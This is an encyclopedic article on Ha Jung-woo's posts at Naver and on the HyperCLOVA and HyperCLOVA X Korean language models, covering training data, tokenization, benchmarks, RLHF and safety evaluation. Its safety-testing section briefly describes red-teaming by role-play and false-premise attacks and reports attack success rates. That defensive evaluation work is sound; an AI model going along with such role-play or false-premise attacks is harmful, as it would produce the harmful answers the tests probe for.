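# Ha Jung-woo and HyperCLOVA: Naver's Korean-centric language models, 2021 to 2026

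## Ha Jung-woo's part in Naver's language models

HyperCLOVA is a family of large language models for Korean that the South Korean internet company Naver unveiled on 25 May 2021. A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write, answer questions and translate. HyperCLOVA's successor, HyperCLOVA X, followed in 2023. During these years Ha Jung-woo, a computer scientist, held senior research posts at Naver and argued publicly that Korea could build such models itself. Korean newspapers often write that he led the development of both, but the researchers who built the models assigned credit differently in their papers.

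### Naver and its Korean text

Naver runs a search engine, sells advertising on it, and has added shopping, payments, maps and cloud computing. Its most useful resource for language models was its users' writing. Naver Blog hosts personal blogs, Naver Café hosts discussion forums, and Knowledge-iN (KiN) lets users answer each other's questions. In a description of its models on Futurium, a European Commission website, Naver's cloud subsidiary wrote that this material had built up over more than 20 years with the users' consent.

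A developer without such sites would have had a harder time finding enough Korean text. Wikipedia is a standard source for English models, but Korean Wikipedia made up 0.04% of the text gathered for HyperCLOVA. *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports that figure and shows that about two thirds of the text came from blogs, online communities and KiN.

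### GPT-3 and the shortage of Korean

Naver measured itself against GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI introduced in 2020. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted in training and hold what the model has learned. The largest HyperCLOVA in the 2021 paper has 82 billion. Such models read and write text in tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words.

GPT-3 became famous for in-context learning, in which the user describes a task in the prompt, perhaps with a few worked examples, and the model does it with no change to its parameters. The older method, fine-tuning, changes the parameters by training the model further on examples of one task. One test in the 2021 paper was sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Fine-tuning used 150,000 labelled reviews, while for in-context learning the researchers put 70 into HyperCLOVA's prompt. Needing so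 few examples would appeal to a company with dozens of small services. Kim and colleagues hoped that a service designer who could not program could build a working prototype alone.

GPT-3's training text included very little Korean. English made up 92.7% of the text, while Korean made up less than 0.02% by character count, according to Kim and colleagues. (The name of the OpenAI file they cite suggests that it counts words, but the proportion is tiny either way.) They added that researchers knew little about how to train a similar model in a language with a different structure, or where the English methods would fail.

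Naver used the contrast to promote HyperCLOVA, announcing at the launch that the model had learned from 6,500 times as much Korean data as GPT-3 (Naver, 2021). A later description on Futurium omits the word "Korean", so HyperCLOVA X's training data as a whole appear to be 6,500 times as large as GPT-3's. That cannot be right, at least for the 2021 model, because Kim and colleagues set out to collect a body of text comparable in size to GPT-3's.

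Naver also had a commercial reason for the project. Kang reported in *Naver Takes a Step Closer to Securing AI Sovereignty* in September 2021 that Naver expected its services to become dependent on global companies if it did no research of its own on essential AI. Naver built HyperCLOVA on a supercomputer it had set up in October 2020, which could perform 700 quadrillion calculations a second.

### Ha's posts at Naver

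Ha joined the company's research arm, Naver Labs, in March 2015, the year he received his doctorate in computer science. According to a Seoul National University notice for a talk he gave there, he was technical lead at Naver Labs until the end of 2016, project manager of Clova Music for a few months, and then leader of CLOVA AI Research from January 2017 to February 2020. CLOVA is Naver's name for its AI products and for the unit that makes them.

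In October 2020 Naver moved its long-range AI researchers out of CLOVA into a separate institute, Naver AI Lab, led by Ha. Lee's *Naver Establishes AI Research Institute* lists the lab's research areas as image and video recognition, new training methods and the next generation of large language models. The lab was to share its results with CLOVA and Naver Labs, and Naver planned to use them in its services. Ha's job therefore included language models from the start, as long-range research rather than product development. In November 2022, when he spoke at the Global HR Forum, he still headed the lab and was also co-director of Naver's joint research centres with Seoul National University and KAIST, a science and technology university.

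He next headed the AI Innovation Center at Naver Cloud, the subsidiary that gives businesses access to HyperCLOVA X. He probably took over in 2023, since he had the job by early January 2024, when The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Establishes AI Safety Research Organization Directly Under CEO Choi Su-yeon* described him as overseeing AI strategy with a team of about 100. A speaker's biography from the trade fair SEMICON Korea, which covers both this post and one he added in 2024, lists his responsibilities as long-term AI research and "global AI ecosystem strategy". Neither description puts him in charge of building HyperCLOVA X.

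Ha's added post was at the Future AI Center, which Naver created on 1 January 2024 and placed directly under its chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon. He kept his job at Naver Cloud, and the title page of his slides for a lecture that April, *초거대AI가 불러온 대변화와 우리의 대응전략* (Ha, 2024), lists both titles. The new centre was responsible for research on making AI systems safer, policies on AI ethics, and managing the risks of HyperCLOVA X. *Naver's approach to AI safety* (Naver, 2024) called it "dedicated to AI safety research" and described the company's red-teaming, in which staff try to provoke the model into harmful or false answers. They tested 14 areas, including hate speech, violence and copyright.

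Naver also included the centre in the AI Safety Framework it announced on 17 June 2024. *Naver's AI Safety Framework* (Naver, 2024) distinguishes loss of control, in which people lose their power over AI systems altogether, from misuse, such as developing biochemical weapons. To watch for loss of control, Naver undertook to assess its most capable systems every three months, or sooner if their capabilities grew sixfold, with computing power as a rough gauge. To address misuse, it considers whether a system serves a general or a special purpose and how much it needs safeguards. Naver must withhold a general-purpose system that needs safeguards until they are in place. A special-purpose system goes only to authorised users, and if it also needs strong safeguards, Naver should not release it at all.

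People from different departments discuss possible risks in the Future AI Center. A risk management working group chooses which of these to take to the board, and the board or its risk management committee decides. So formally, Ha's centre could raise concerns about HyperCLOVA X but had no final say over its release.

Ha left Naver in June 2025, when President Lee Jae-myung appointed him the government's first senior secretary for AI. The Korea Times reported the appointment on June 15 in *Korea names inaugural senior secretary for AI* (2025).

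### Who built the models

The claim that Ha led the work appears mostly in articles about his government jobs. When he joined the president's staff, The Asia Business Daily's *Ha Jungwoo from Naver and Bae Kyunghoon from LG Take the Lead* credited him with having "spearheaded" HyperCLOVA X. When he was nominated to a national AI committee in August 2026, the ZDNet Korea reporter 김 (2026) wrote in *하정우, 국가AI전략위 상근부위원장으로* that he had led the development of both models while holding posts at the AI Lab, the AI Innovation Center and the Future AI Center. 김 did not explain what Ha's leadership involved. The Future AI Center opened in 2024, too late for his post there to have played a part in creating either model.

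Ha is the 35th of 37 authors on the 2021 paper. Boseop Kim, HyoungSeok Kim and Sang-Woo Lee are listed first and marked as equal contributors. In computer science, the first authors usually did most of the work, and the last ones supervised it or made it possible. By that convention, Ha would be one of the senior figures, which fits his job, but not the most senior, because Woomyoung Park and then Nako Sung are listed after him.

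The affiliations are more informative than the author order. Of the 37 authors, 33 list CLOVA and only five list the AI Lab (some list more than one affiliation), so HyperCLOVA came largely from the unit that Naver had separated from Ha's lab the previous autumn. His lab's share was small but not trivial, since Sang-Woo Lee, one of the three joint first authors, belonged to both. All three first authors spoke about the models at Naver's developer conference that November, according to AVING's *Pangyo Technovalley Weekly News, News from the First week of December*. HyoungSeok Kim and Lee talked about what should come after a Korean GPT-3, and Boseop Kim presented experiments with a model for both Korean and English.

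The record is clearer for HyperCLOVA X, because the HyperCLOVA X Team's *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024) ends with a list of several hundred people by role. Sung is project director. Seungho Choi, Jung Hwa Lim and, again, Sang-Woo Lee are program leads, and other people are listed as technical, research, engineering, safety and product leads. Ha is on the advisory board with Kyunghyun Cho and Joonsuk Park. Some people have more than one role, including Park, who also coordinated the writing, but Ha is listed only as an advisor. He therefore probably did not lead the project, since the report lists Sung as its director.

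Still, an author list leaves out much of what a research head does, such as hiring people, arguing for budgets and computers, and persuading executives to be patient with a line of work for several years. Without this work there may be no paper. A name near the end can also be a courtesy to rank, so Ha's place in the 2021 list doesn't prove that he did technical work on the model. The word "advisory" may reflect his position at Naver in the spring of 2024 more than his influence when the project began. Some contributions also predate the project. The team trained HyperCLOVA X on NSML, an in-house computing platform, and the 2017 paper that the report cites for NSML lists both Sung and Ha as authors.

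Accounts by the people involved would settle more than the credits can, but few exist. The fullest is an interview with Kang Min Yoo, a researcher who joined in July 2020 and another of the five authors from the AI Lab. In Naver's *Technology that opens a new world* (2024), Yoo dates the start of the HyperCLOVA project to September 2020, a month before the AI Lab opened as a separate institute. The basic structure of HyperCLOVA X was nearly final by the end of 2022, but he admits that he and his colleagues had little sense of how such a model would help ordinary users. Then ChatGPT showed how well a model could follow plain instructions, and Koreans began using it in large numbers. Yoo's greatest fear was that ChatGPT would be better than HyperCLOVA X in Korean. In January 2023 he pressed the organisation to build a model that followed instructions, and got a task force for the work.

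Yoo does not mention Ha, but this is weak evidence about Ha's role, because the source is a company profile of one employee, told from his point of view, rather than a history of the project. Yoo describes a researcher arguing to superiors for a major change of direction. Approving the task force was also a real decision, and Ha, Sung or someone above them both may have made it.

Ha's own statements from the period are of little help in establishing his role, because he was speaking for the company. When the HyperCLOVA paper was accepted at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing, he told the press that Naver had concentrated its investment on very large models since the second half of 2020 and was now seeing results. Naver included the remark in its release, but he did not describe his own work. The SEMICON Korea biography mentions more than 40 papers at top conferences in five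 years but does not credit him with either model.

"Led the development" is therefore too strong for Ha's part in HyperCLOVA X, and at best a loose description of his part in the 2021 model. If the phrase fits any one person, it is Sung, who was the last author in 2021 and the project director in 2024. Sung also presented the smaller versions of HyperCLOVA X that Naver released in April 2025 for anyone in Korea to use, as head of the company's hyperscale AI division, according to the news report *Naver claims its open source HyperClova AI models can rival ChatGPT 4o*. However, MLex's *South Korea fears losing race for AI leadership, Naver's AI expert says* (2024), based on an interview with Ha, describes him as heading Naver's "AI development operations". That could be a reporter's shorthand for his two centres, or it could mean he had more authority over the models than the technical report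 indicates.

His work as an advocate is much better documented. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Ha Jungwoo Appointed as Chief of AI for Lee Administration* reports that he sometimes attended more than 40 seminars, forums and lectures in a month, and that he told officials bluntly what the industry thought of their policies. One of its sources calls him the key figure in putting sovereign AI (AI that a country builds and controls itself) on the policy agenda. The profile lists each of his posts at Naver but does not mention HyperCLOVA.

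## HyperCLOVA in 2021: data, tokenizer, training and results

When Naver launched HyperCLOVA in May 2021, it said the model had 204 billion parameters, which would have made it larger than GPT-3. But the largest model in the paper that Kim's team presented at EMNLP that November has 82 billion.

### The 204-billion-parameter model

Naver probably did build the bigger model but published no test results for it. The best evidence that it was built is an article Ha (하 in Korean script) wrote with three colleagues that September, *네이버 AI플랫폼 CLOVA 그리고 초대규모 AI HyperCLOVA* (하, 박 and colleagues, 2021). They wrote that Naver had developed models of up to 205 billion parameters. The models already used in search and shopping had 39 billion and 82 billion.

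Naver's computer could have trained a model with 204 billion parameters. At the speed it reached with the 82-billion-parameter model, training the larger one on the same amount of text would have taken about 33 days, and the machine had already been running for seven months at the launch. Kim and colleagues do not mention a model of that size. They say that their models had not all reached the same point in training, so the largest may have been unfinished when they ran their tests.

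VentureBeat quoted Jack Clark, whom it identified as OpenAI's policy director, calling HyperCLOVA "notable" partly because of its scale. Its announced size of 204 billion parameters was close to that of PanGu-Alpha, a Chinese-language model of up to 200 billion parameters that Huawei researchers had described a month earlier. In August 2023, KED Global's *Naver eyes global market with new LLM HyperCLOVA X* gave the same 204 billion figure for HyperCLOVA's successor.

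### The training text

Kim's team gathered 561.8 billion tokens. Blogs supplied 273.6 billion, forums 83.3 billion, news 73.8 billion, readers' comments 41.1 billion and the question-and-answer site KiN 27.3 billion. The rest came from smaller collections, including the English and Japanese Wikipedias. Korean made up 97% of the tokens and English 2%.

Much of the raw text was poor. The team trained a simple classifier to tell encyclopedia articles from ordinary web pages, then discarded documents that looked too little like encyclopedia articles. They also removed duplicates, advertising and very short or repetitive pages. Reviews were especially repetitive because a rule about their length led people to pad them. From KiN, the team kept only answers accepted by the questioner or written by certified experts such as doctors and lawyers, and they dropped accepted answers by users with low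 reputation scores.

For the paper's main tests, Kim and colleagues sampled from this collection at random and compared their models after training on 150 billion tokens, about 27% of the total. The 560 billion tokens in Naver's publicity are the size of the whole collection.

Naver's researchers later found that the source of the training text mattered more than they had expected. In *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2022) trained 1.3-billion-parameter versions of HyperCLOVA on one source each. Given 70 examples in the prompt, the model trained only on blogs judged 83.5% of film reviews correctly, almost as many as a model trained on the full mixture (84.6%). The forum model scored 57.8% and the news model 50.7%. Always giving the more common answer would score 50.4%. The amount of text doesn't explain the gap, because a model trained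 on 54 billion tokens of blogs still scored 83.1%, while the news model was trained on 73 billion tokens.

The news model could not learn from examples to sort news headlines by topic. It scored 48.0 with no examples and 14.4 with 70. Training on KiN or encyclopedias alone failed in most tests, but training on both together succeeded. Shin and colleagues saw much smaller differences when they fine-tuned the models, so the finding is about learning from a prompt, and mostly about small models. Still, it suggests that Naver's great advantage was its blogs, more than its Korean text in general.

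### Splitting Korean words

Before a model can read text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. GPT-3's tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding (BPE). It starts from single bytes and repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbours until its vocabulary reaches the desired size. An English letter takes one byte, but a Korean character, which represents a whole syllable, takes three.

Korean writes the noun 분야 ("field") and the particle 의 ("of") together as 분야의, "of the field". Byte-level BPE starts with the word's nine bytes and joins them by frequency alone, regardless of where the noun ends. It may leave fragments of a character as tokens, or it may fuse the noun with its particle. *KLUE* (2021), the paper that introduced a set of Korean language tests, gives an example of such fusion, in which plain BPE working on characters rather than bytes turned 분야의 into a single token. The model then has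 one token for "of the field" and perhaps others for "in the field" and "field" as the topic of a sentence, and has to learn separately that they share a noun.

HyperCLOVA's tokenizer first runs a morpheme analyser, which splits words into their grammatical parts, such as 분야의 into 분야 and 의. BPE then works only within these parts, so a noun keeps the same token or tokens whatever particle follows it.

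The problem was common in ordinary text. In *An Empirical Study of Tokenization Strategies for Various Korean NLP Tasks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2020) found that 6.6% of plain BPE tokens crossed a boundary between morphemes with a vocabulary of 4,000 tokens, and 37.2% did with a vocabulary of 64,000. But splitting text at these boundaries produces more tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the average sentence in their translation test grew from 30 tokens to 51, partly because their method used a token for every space.

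To test the choice on HyperCLOVA, Kim and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models with three tokenizers. On sorting news headlines into seven topics, the morpheme-aware version had an F1 score of 58.67, compared with 48.32 for byte-level BPE and 23.94 for character-level BPE. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed and mistaken labels. Character-level BPE did so badly because its vocabulary lacked some characters, such as 젝, the third syllable of 프로젝트 ("project"), so any headline with that word was missing a syllable.

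The other gains over byte-level BPE were smaller. In reading comprehension, the share of exact answers rose from 51.26% to 55.28%, while scores for sentence similarity and translation into Korean hardly changed. Translation from Korean into English got slightly worse, falling from 4.61 to 3.83 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100. Both scores are too low for the translations to be much use.

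Park's team had found nearly the reverse with models trained for each task. Morpheme-aware splitting did best on translation in both directions, and plain BPE did best only on reading comprehension. So the method was a reasonable choice for Korean, but its benefit depended on the task and the kind of model. The ten-point gain on headlines also rests on only three trials, and Shin and colleagues later found the test so noisy that they doubled the number of trials. Their model with the same tokenizer scored 59.57, which supports at least the higher of the two scores behind that gain.

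### Training and its cost

HyperCLOVA has the same basic design as GPT-3. The team built eight sizes, from 137 million to 82 billion parameters. They did this mainly because OpenAI had analysed GPT-3 thoroughly at 13 billion and 175 billion parameters but at no size in between, where a company might find a model it could afford to run.

Naver trained the largest on 1,024 of Nvidia's A100 chips, and 150 billion tokens took 13.4 days. Kim and colleagues do not report the total computation, but a standard rule of thumb gives an estimate. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token:

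6 × 82 billion × 150 billion ≈ 7.4 × 10²² operations

This works out to an average of about 62 trillion operations per second per chip over the 13.4 days. All the chips together would have performed about 64 quadrillion per second, or 9% of the 700 quadrillion that Naver quoted for its supercomputer. Such ratings are theoretical maximums, and actual performance is normally well below them.

Shin and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model on 150 billion tokens in about 18 hours, using the same number of chips. As a rough check, the same rule gives only 18 trillion operations a second per chip, which is plausible because it is hard to keep a thousand chips busy with a small model. The 82-billion-parameter model was 63 times as large but took only 18 times as long to train.

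### Results from a few examples

The main tests used in-context learning. In the reading comprehension test, for example, the prompt contained a passage, four questions about it with their answers, and a fifth question for the model to answer. The comparison scores came from much smaller models that other researchers had trained for each task.

| Test | Examples in the prompt | HyperCLOVA 82B | Smaller model trained for the task |
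|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (accuracy) | 70 | 88.2 | 89.7 |
| Reading comprehension (F1) | 4 | 84.9 | 86.7 |
| Korean to English (BLEU) | 4 | 10.4 | 40.3 |
| English to Korean (BLEU) | 4 | 31.8 | 40.4 |
| News topics (F1) | 70 | 72.7 | 82.6 |
| Sentence similarity (F1) | 40 | 65.1 | 75.9 |

HyperCLOVA did worse in all six comparisons. On film reviews, the researchers tried 12 different sets of 70 examples, and even the best set scored 89.2, just below the trained model. HyperCLOVA failed at translation into English, which Kim and colleagues attributed to the small share of English in the training text.

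The comparisons in the last two rows favor HyperCLOVA because the other scores come from multilingual BERT, an older model covering 104 languages, which finished last on both tasks among the nine models tested in *KLUE*. A Korean model with 337 million parameters scored 85.7 on news topics and 86.6 on sentence similarity in the same paper. According to 하 and colleagues, Naver had helped create the KLUE tests partly to measure HyperCLOVA accurately.

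Larger models generally did better, but not "monotonically" as the paper claims, which would mean that performance never fell as size increased. In the paper's table, the sentence similarity score drops from 59.5 at 137 million parameters to 52.2 at 760 million, and is only 61.6 at 39 billion.

The paper's claim of "state of the art" results applied to in-context learning on Korean tests, where HyperCLOVA had almost no published competition, and not to the best known score on each test. Competition soon followed in 2021, when KakaoBrain, the AI research company of Naver's rival Kakao, released a Korean model with about 6 billion parameters. KakaoBrain reported a score of 78.0 on news topics, well above the 72.7 of a HyperCLOVA model 13 times its size. Its model scored slightly lower than HyperCLOVA on film reviews (87.8) and sentence similarity (64.3). These are Kakao's own measurements,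 and the company withdrew a separate table of fine-tuning results because the comparison was unfair.

The paper has no direct comparison with GPT-3, in the main text or in any of the six appendices, though one would have been more informative. The closest is a chart in the second appendix, which shows that HyperCLOVA's errors in predicting text shrank with size and training in the pattern already known from GPT-3. Ha and colleagues nevertheless boasted that HyperCLOVA had the best Korean understanding and generation in the world, and called GPT-3 practically unusable for Korean. They may well have been right about the ranking in 2021, but they inferred it from how little Korean was in GPT-3's training data, and Naver had not published a test of it.

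### P-tuning

HyperCLOVA beat the trained models on film reviews once the researchers used p-tuning, a method from *GPT Understands, Too* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021). A language model turns each token of a prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. P-tuning adds vectors that correspond to no word and trains them on examples to improve the model's answers. The model's own parameters stay fixed, so one large model can serve many tasks, each with its own small set of vectors.

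With p-tuning, the 39-billion-parameter model reached 93.0% on film reviews, against 91.1% for the best fine-tuned rival, a Korean version of RoBERTa. This is the paper's strongest result, but p-tuning used all 150,000 labelled reviews rather than a handful of examples. The results with less data are perhaps more useful to a company. With 4,000 reviews, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 90.7%, while multilingual BERT, fine-tuned on the same number, scored 78.0%.

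The team also tried p-tuning on a problem from Naver's smart speakers. A user asks for a song by the singer IU and then says only "How old?", and the model has to rewrite this as "How old is IU?" P-tuning raised the 39-billion model's BLEU score from 47.7 to 73.8 with no examples in the prompt. With three examples the score went from 65.8 to 71.2, so once the vectors were in place, the examples seem to have been no help. (The 13-billion model still benefited from them.)

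P-tuning requires access to the model's internals, because the training has to calculate how changing each vector would change the answer. Kim and colleagues proposed offering that calculation as a service, so that outside developers could tune their own prompts without a large cluster of chips.

### HyperCLOVA Studio

The service was to be part of HyperCLOVA Studio, a website where people could write prompts, see the results and connect them to their own software. It resembled OpenAI's Playground and ran the 39-billion- and 82-billion-parameter models, by then trained on 300 billion tokens. In September 2021 it was still in internal testing. Naver's designers used it to make chatbots with a given personality, such as a boastful penguin, from a line or two of description and a few sample exchanges.

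Naver also used HyperCLOVA to generate training data for a small classifier meant to recognise 20 kinds of customer request, such as asking whether food was available to take away. With one real example of each kind, the classifier was right 26.8% of the time. Adding 25 sentences written by HyperCLOVA for each kind raised this to 79.2%. HyperCLOVA wrote suitable sentences for 18 of the kinds but mostly failed on the other two.

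In the best-known test, HyperCLOVA wrote titles for sales events on Naver's shopping site. A designer spent less than ten minutes preparing five examples for it, each with product keywords, a date and a title. The researchers compared it with mT5, a Google model with 580 million parameters that they had fine-tuned on 400,000 examples. Nine experts judged the titles in pairs. They preferred HyperCLOVA's in 45.6% of cases and mT5's in 35.0%, and rated the rest as ties. They also compared HyperCLOVA's titles with ones by human professionals, preferring HyperCLOVA's in 33.3% of cases and the professionals' in 31.1%, and rating 35.6% as ties.

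That is a good result for ten minutes' work, although HyperCLOVA's lead over the professionals is tiny. The percentages are consistent with 180 judgements, 20 from each expert, which would mean HyperCLOVA won by four judgements. BLEU, which measures overlap with the human titles, is a poor guide here. HyperCLOVA scored 5.7 and mT5 scored 13.3, yet the experts preferred HyperCLOVA's titles. For one set of bathroom products, mT5 wrote "Interior foot-mat event for spring season" and HyperCLOVA wrote "Items that can change bathroom mood".

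The article by Ha and colleagues showcases the same application, but describes it less carefully. It presents three event titles as HyperCLOVA's output, including one for dog clothes, "For puppies in the winter season", but all three appear in Kim and colleagues as examples in the prompt, which were supposed to come from a designer. Perhaps the designer had reused titles that the model wrote earlier. The article also says planners judged 99% of the event titles fit for use, whereas Kim and colleagues give that figure for advertising headlines, a related task.

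An appendix qualifies the hope that a designer could build a prototype alone within a few hours. Writing a good prompt still required some implicit knowledge of machine learning, running a large model was expensive, and prompting could not produce a skill, such as writing code, that was missing from the training text.

### Misuse, bias and energy

The paper ends its main text with a statement on risks, and its main example is the recent case of Luda, a chatbot from a Korean start-up. Users had sexually abused the chatbot, and it had given hostile answers about gender and race. Its developers had also failed to remove all the private information from its data. Kim and colleagues warned that hate speech in training data could encourage misuse, and that large models pick up biases from their training data.

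HyperCLOVA was open to the same dangers, since its training data included 41 billion tokens of readers' comments. The team dropped documents with too much swearing and masked identity, telephone and bank account numbers. They deliberately kept some details that could not identify anyone on their own, such as the age and sex encoded in a Korean resident registration number. Filters on users' input and the model's output were still only a proposal for Studio. The team accepted that larger models would increase energy consumption and suggested more efficient chips. They did not report how much electricity HyperCLOVA had used or any measurements of its bias.

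## HyperCLOVA X from 2023: design, results and successors

Naver launched HyperCLOVA X in August 2023. The public could use it through a chat service, CLOVA X, and businesses could use it through CLOVA Studio, but Naver did not release the model's parameters. The *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report*, published in April 2024, describes two versions in detail, the larger HCX-L and the smaller HCX-S. It lists the sizes of the open models used for comparison, but not the sizes of HCX-L and HCX-S.

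### Less Korean, more English and code

Naver trained the 2021 model on text that was 97% Korean. For its successor, Naver cut the Korean share to about a third. Another third was multilingual, mostly English with some Japanese, German, French and other languages, and the last third was code. The team describes this as increasing the share of Korean, which is true only compared with American models.

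The new mixture fixed HyperCLOVA's weakness in coding and its near inability to translate into English. HCX-L scored 95.2 on Korean-to-English translation by xCOMET, an automatic measure, level with GPT-4 at 95.3. From English into Korean, it scored 93.8 to GPT-4's 89.0. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, it solved 55% at the first attempt, about twice the rate of Meta's LLaMA 2 70B.

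HCX-L answered 24% of a set of real search-engine queries in English, compared with 37% for LLaMA 2. The team attributes HCX-L's lower score to a lack of knowledge of Western culture.

An experiment with HCX-S suggests that a model needs very little Korean in the later stage of training, when it learns to follow instructions. The team trained it on 10,000 examples in English, then repeated the training with 50 of them translated into Korean. The second version scored nearly 13 points higher on Korean instructions. But HCX-S had already been trained on a great deal of Korean, so the result doesn't mean that a developer could do without Korean text.

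### Instruction tuning and human feedback

HyperCLOVA continued whatever text it was given, so users had to write prompts whose natural continuation was the answer they wanted. Naver trained HyperCLOVA X in two steps to respond to plain requests.

The first was supervised fine-tuning on requests paired with good answers. The model processed whole conversations, but training corrected only its errors in the assistant's part.

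The second was reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compared answers to the same request, and the team used their choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score, *r*. The reward model began as a copy of the fine-tuned model with a new final layer. Its training minimised this quantity:

loss = −log σ(*r* of the preferred answer − *r* of the rejected answer)

The function σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. If the scores are equal, the reward model gives the preferred answer a 50% chance of being the better one. If that answer leads by two points, the chance is 88% and the loss is smaller. The team trained the reward model on the comparisons only once, because it began to overfit after that.

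HyperCLOVA X then wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization adjusted HyperCLOVA X to raise this total:

*r* − 0.04 × (drift from the fine-tuned model)

The drift measures how much the model's probabilities for the next token have changed. Without the penalty, a model can learn to give odd answers that the reward model scores too highly.

Training of this kind often makes answers longer, as it did here. The team collected more human feedback on overlong answers and stopped training early when tests of length and format showed that it had gone too far. The team also added a penalty for repetition.

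### Korean in half the tokens

HyperCLOVA X kept the morpheme-aware approach to splitting Korean words, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The team tested it against other tokenizers on 1,000 Korean web documents. The average document took 676 tokens with Naver's tokenizer, 1,420 with GPT-4's and 2,079 with LLaMA's.

Developers usually charge by the token, and each token takes computation. At the same price per token, the Korean documents would cost less than half as much to process with HyperCLOVA X as with GPT-4. Using fewer tokens per document also lets more text fit into the model at once. Naver did the last tenth of the training on passages of 32,768 tokens, enough for about 48 of these documents with its own tokenizer or 23 with GPT-4's. The two tokenizers were nearly equal for English, but Naver's needed 18% more tokens for code.

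The advantage later shrank. In the January 2026 report *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think*, Naver measured 2.15 characters of general Korean per token for its newest tokenizer and 1.56 for OpenAI's, a lead of 38%. By then Naver was starting from an open tokenizer, such as OpenAI's, and replacing the Korean entries with its own.

### The comparison with GPT-4

The team described HyperCLOVA X's combined abilities in the two languages as "on par with GPT-4". They based this claim on four tests, comparing the model with the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI offered in March 2024. Newer models have long since surpassed that version.

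| Test | Language | HCX-L | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAE-RAE Bench | Korean | 84.14 | 65.60 |
| KoBigBench | Korean | 78.68 | 78.38 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) | English | 53.51 | 64.26 |
| AGIEval | English | 53.25 | 60.00 |
| Average | | 67.39 | 67.06 |

BBH has 23 difficult reasoning tasks, and AGIEval uses questions from exams such as college entrance tests. Naver wrote KoBigBench, on which HCX-L and GPT-4 tied. GPT-4 was clearly better on both English tests, so the averages are equal only because HCX-L scored higher on HAE-RAE. Without HAE-RAE, HCX-L averages 61.8 and GPT-4 67.5.

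Son, Lee and colleagues (2023), working outside Naver, designed *HAE-RAE Bench* to measure knowledge of Korea rather than reasoning. Of its 1,538 multiple-choice questions, 727 are about vocabulary. Some of these ask for the official Korean equivalent of a foreign or technical term, and others, taken from a television quiz show, ask for a rare word that fits a definition. The remaining questions cover history, general knowledge (largely pop music, drama and geography) and reading comprehension.

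HCX-L's lead came mostly from vocabulary. It chose the right equivalent for 82% of the foreign words, compared with 38% for GPT-4. The scores work out to 285 more correct answers for HCX-L than for GPT-4, 259 of them on vocabulary. HCX-L also did better on history, by 94% to 80%. The two were equal on reading comprehension (81%), and GPT-4 was a point ahead on general knowledge. So HyperCLOVA X knew many more Korean words, but the test gives little reason to think it understood an ordinary Korean passage better.

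### What KMMLU found

The comparison did not include *KMMLU* (Son, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a larger test of Korean knowledge with 35,030 questions in 45 subjects, taken from Korean exams, mostly for professional licences. The paper isn't fully independent of Naver, since four of its nine authors worked at Naver Cloud, including Kang Min Yoo, who had pressed for a model that followed instructions. Even so, its results are less favourable to HyperCLOVA X than those in Naver's own report.

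On KMMLU, GPT-4 scored 59.95% and HCX-L 53.40%. Google's Gemini Pro scored 50.18%, and the best open model, Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen, scored 50.83%. Most of the licence exams require 80% to pass. If KMMLU were added to the four tests in Naver's comparison, GPT-4 would average 65.6 and HCX-L 64.6, although Son and colleagues tested a slightly older version of GPT-4 than Naver did.

They also picked out 1,305 questions that require knowledge of Korea. Naver's team cites them as finding that HyperCLOVA X beat GPT-4 on these questions, but the table in the cited paper shows GPT-4 ahead, 51.21% to 50.00%. Naver's team may have relied on an earlier version of the paper. HCX-L scored higher than GPT-4 on the questions about Korean culture, 47.9% to 41.6%, but lower on those about law. It had a clear lead in only two of the 45 subjects, patents and Korean history, and its history score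 was still poor, at 42% to GPT-4's 35%.

One result favours Naver. Son and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step in Korean before answering a subset of 4,104 harder questions. HCX-L's score rose from 17% to 27%, while that of a newer version of GPT-4 fell from 31% to 25%. GPT-4 improved in science and engineering but dropped sharply in the humanities and social sciences. They suspect that models trained mainly on other languages give unreliable explanations when the subject is specific to Korea.

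They also checked whether the models had been trained on the questions, by giving each model the beginning of a question and comparing its output with the real continuation. In a check based on 2,000 questions, HyperCLOVA X reproduced substantial parts of 69 samples and GPT-4 of 21. The researchers think HyperCLOVA X was trained on web pages that quoted some of the exams, which would help it a little but not enough to explain its score.

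### Safety testing

Naver collected training data while searching for harmful answers. An annotator chose a topic and a method of attack, such as role-play or a false premise, and sent the same message to several HyperCLOVA X models at once. The annotator scored each answer from 0 to 7. If none was perfect, they wrote a better one, preferably offering safe information or an alternative rather than a flat refusal. The conversation then continued from the most harmful answer, for up to seven turns. Naver used the scores to train the reward model and the rewritten answers for fine-tuning.

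To test how well this worked, the team translated and revised 305 attack conversations from a collection by the American company Anthropic. Attacks succeeded 5.93% of the time against HCX-S and 7.42% against HCX-L, so the larger model was somewhat more vulnerable. The team gives no figure for GPT-4 for comparison.

A second test included GPT-4. Naver's red-teamers attacked the models in 339 conversations and rated the answers from 0 (harmful) to 7 (safe). GPT-4 averaged 4.23, HCX-S 4.21 and HCX-L 3.82. Naver's own testers thus rated the smaller model, HCX-S, about as safe as GPT-4, and HCX-L, which Naver had compared with GPT-4 for ability, as less safe. All three averages are close to the middle of the scale.

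The 2021 paper had warned about bias without measuring it. For HyperCLOVA X, the team measured it with KoBBQ, a set of questions about Korean stereotypes that Naver had helped to create. Some questions describe two people from different groups and ask which one did something, but give too little information to tell, so the right answer is that it can't be known. HCX-L gave that answer 74% of the time and HCX-S only 40%. When HCX-S guessed, its answers leaned towards the stereotype more than those of any of the other six models tested, so its good safety ratings in conversation did not extend to bias.

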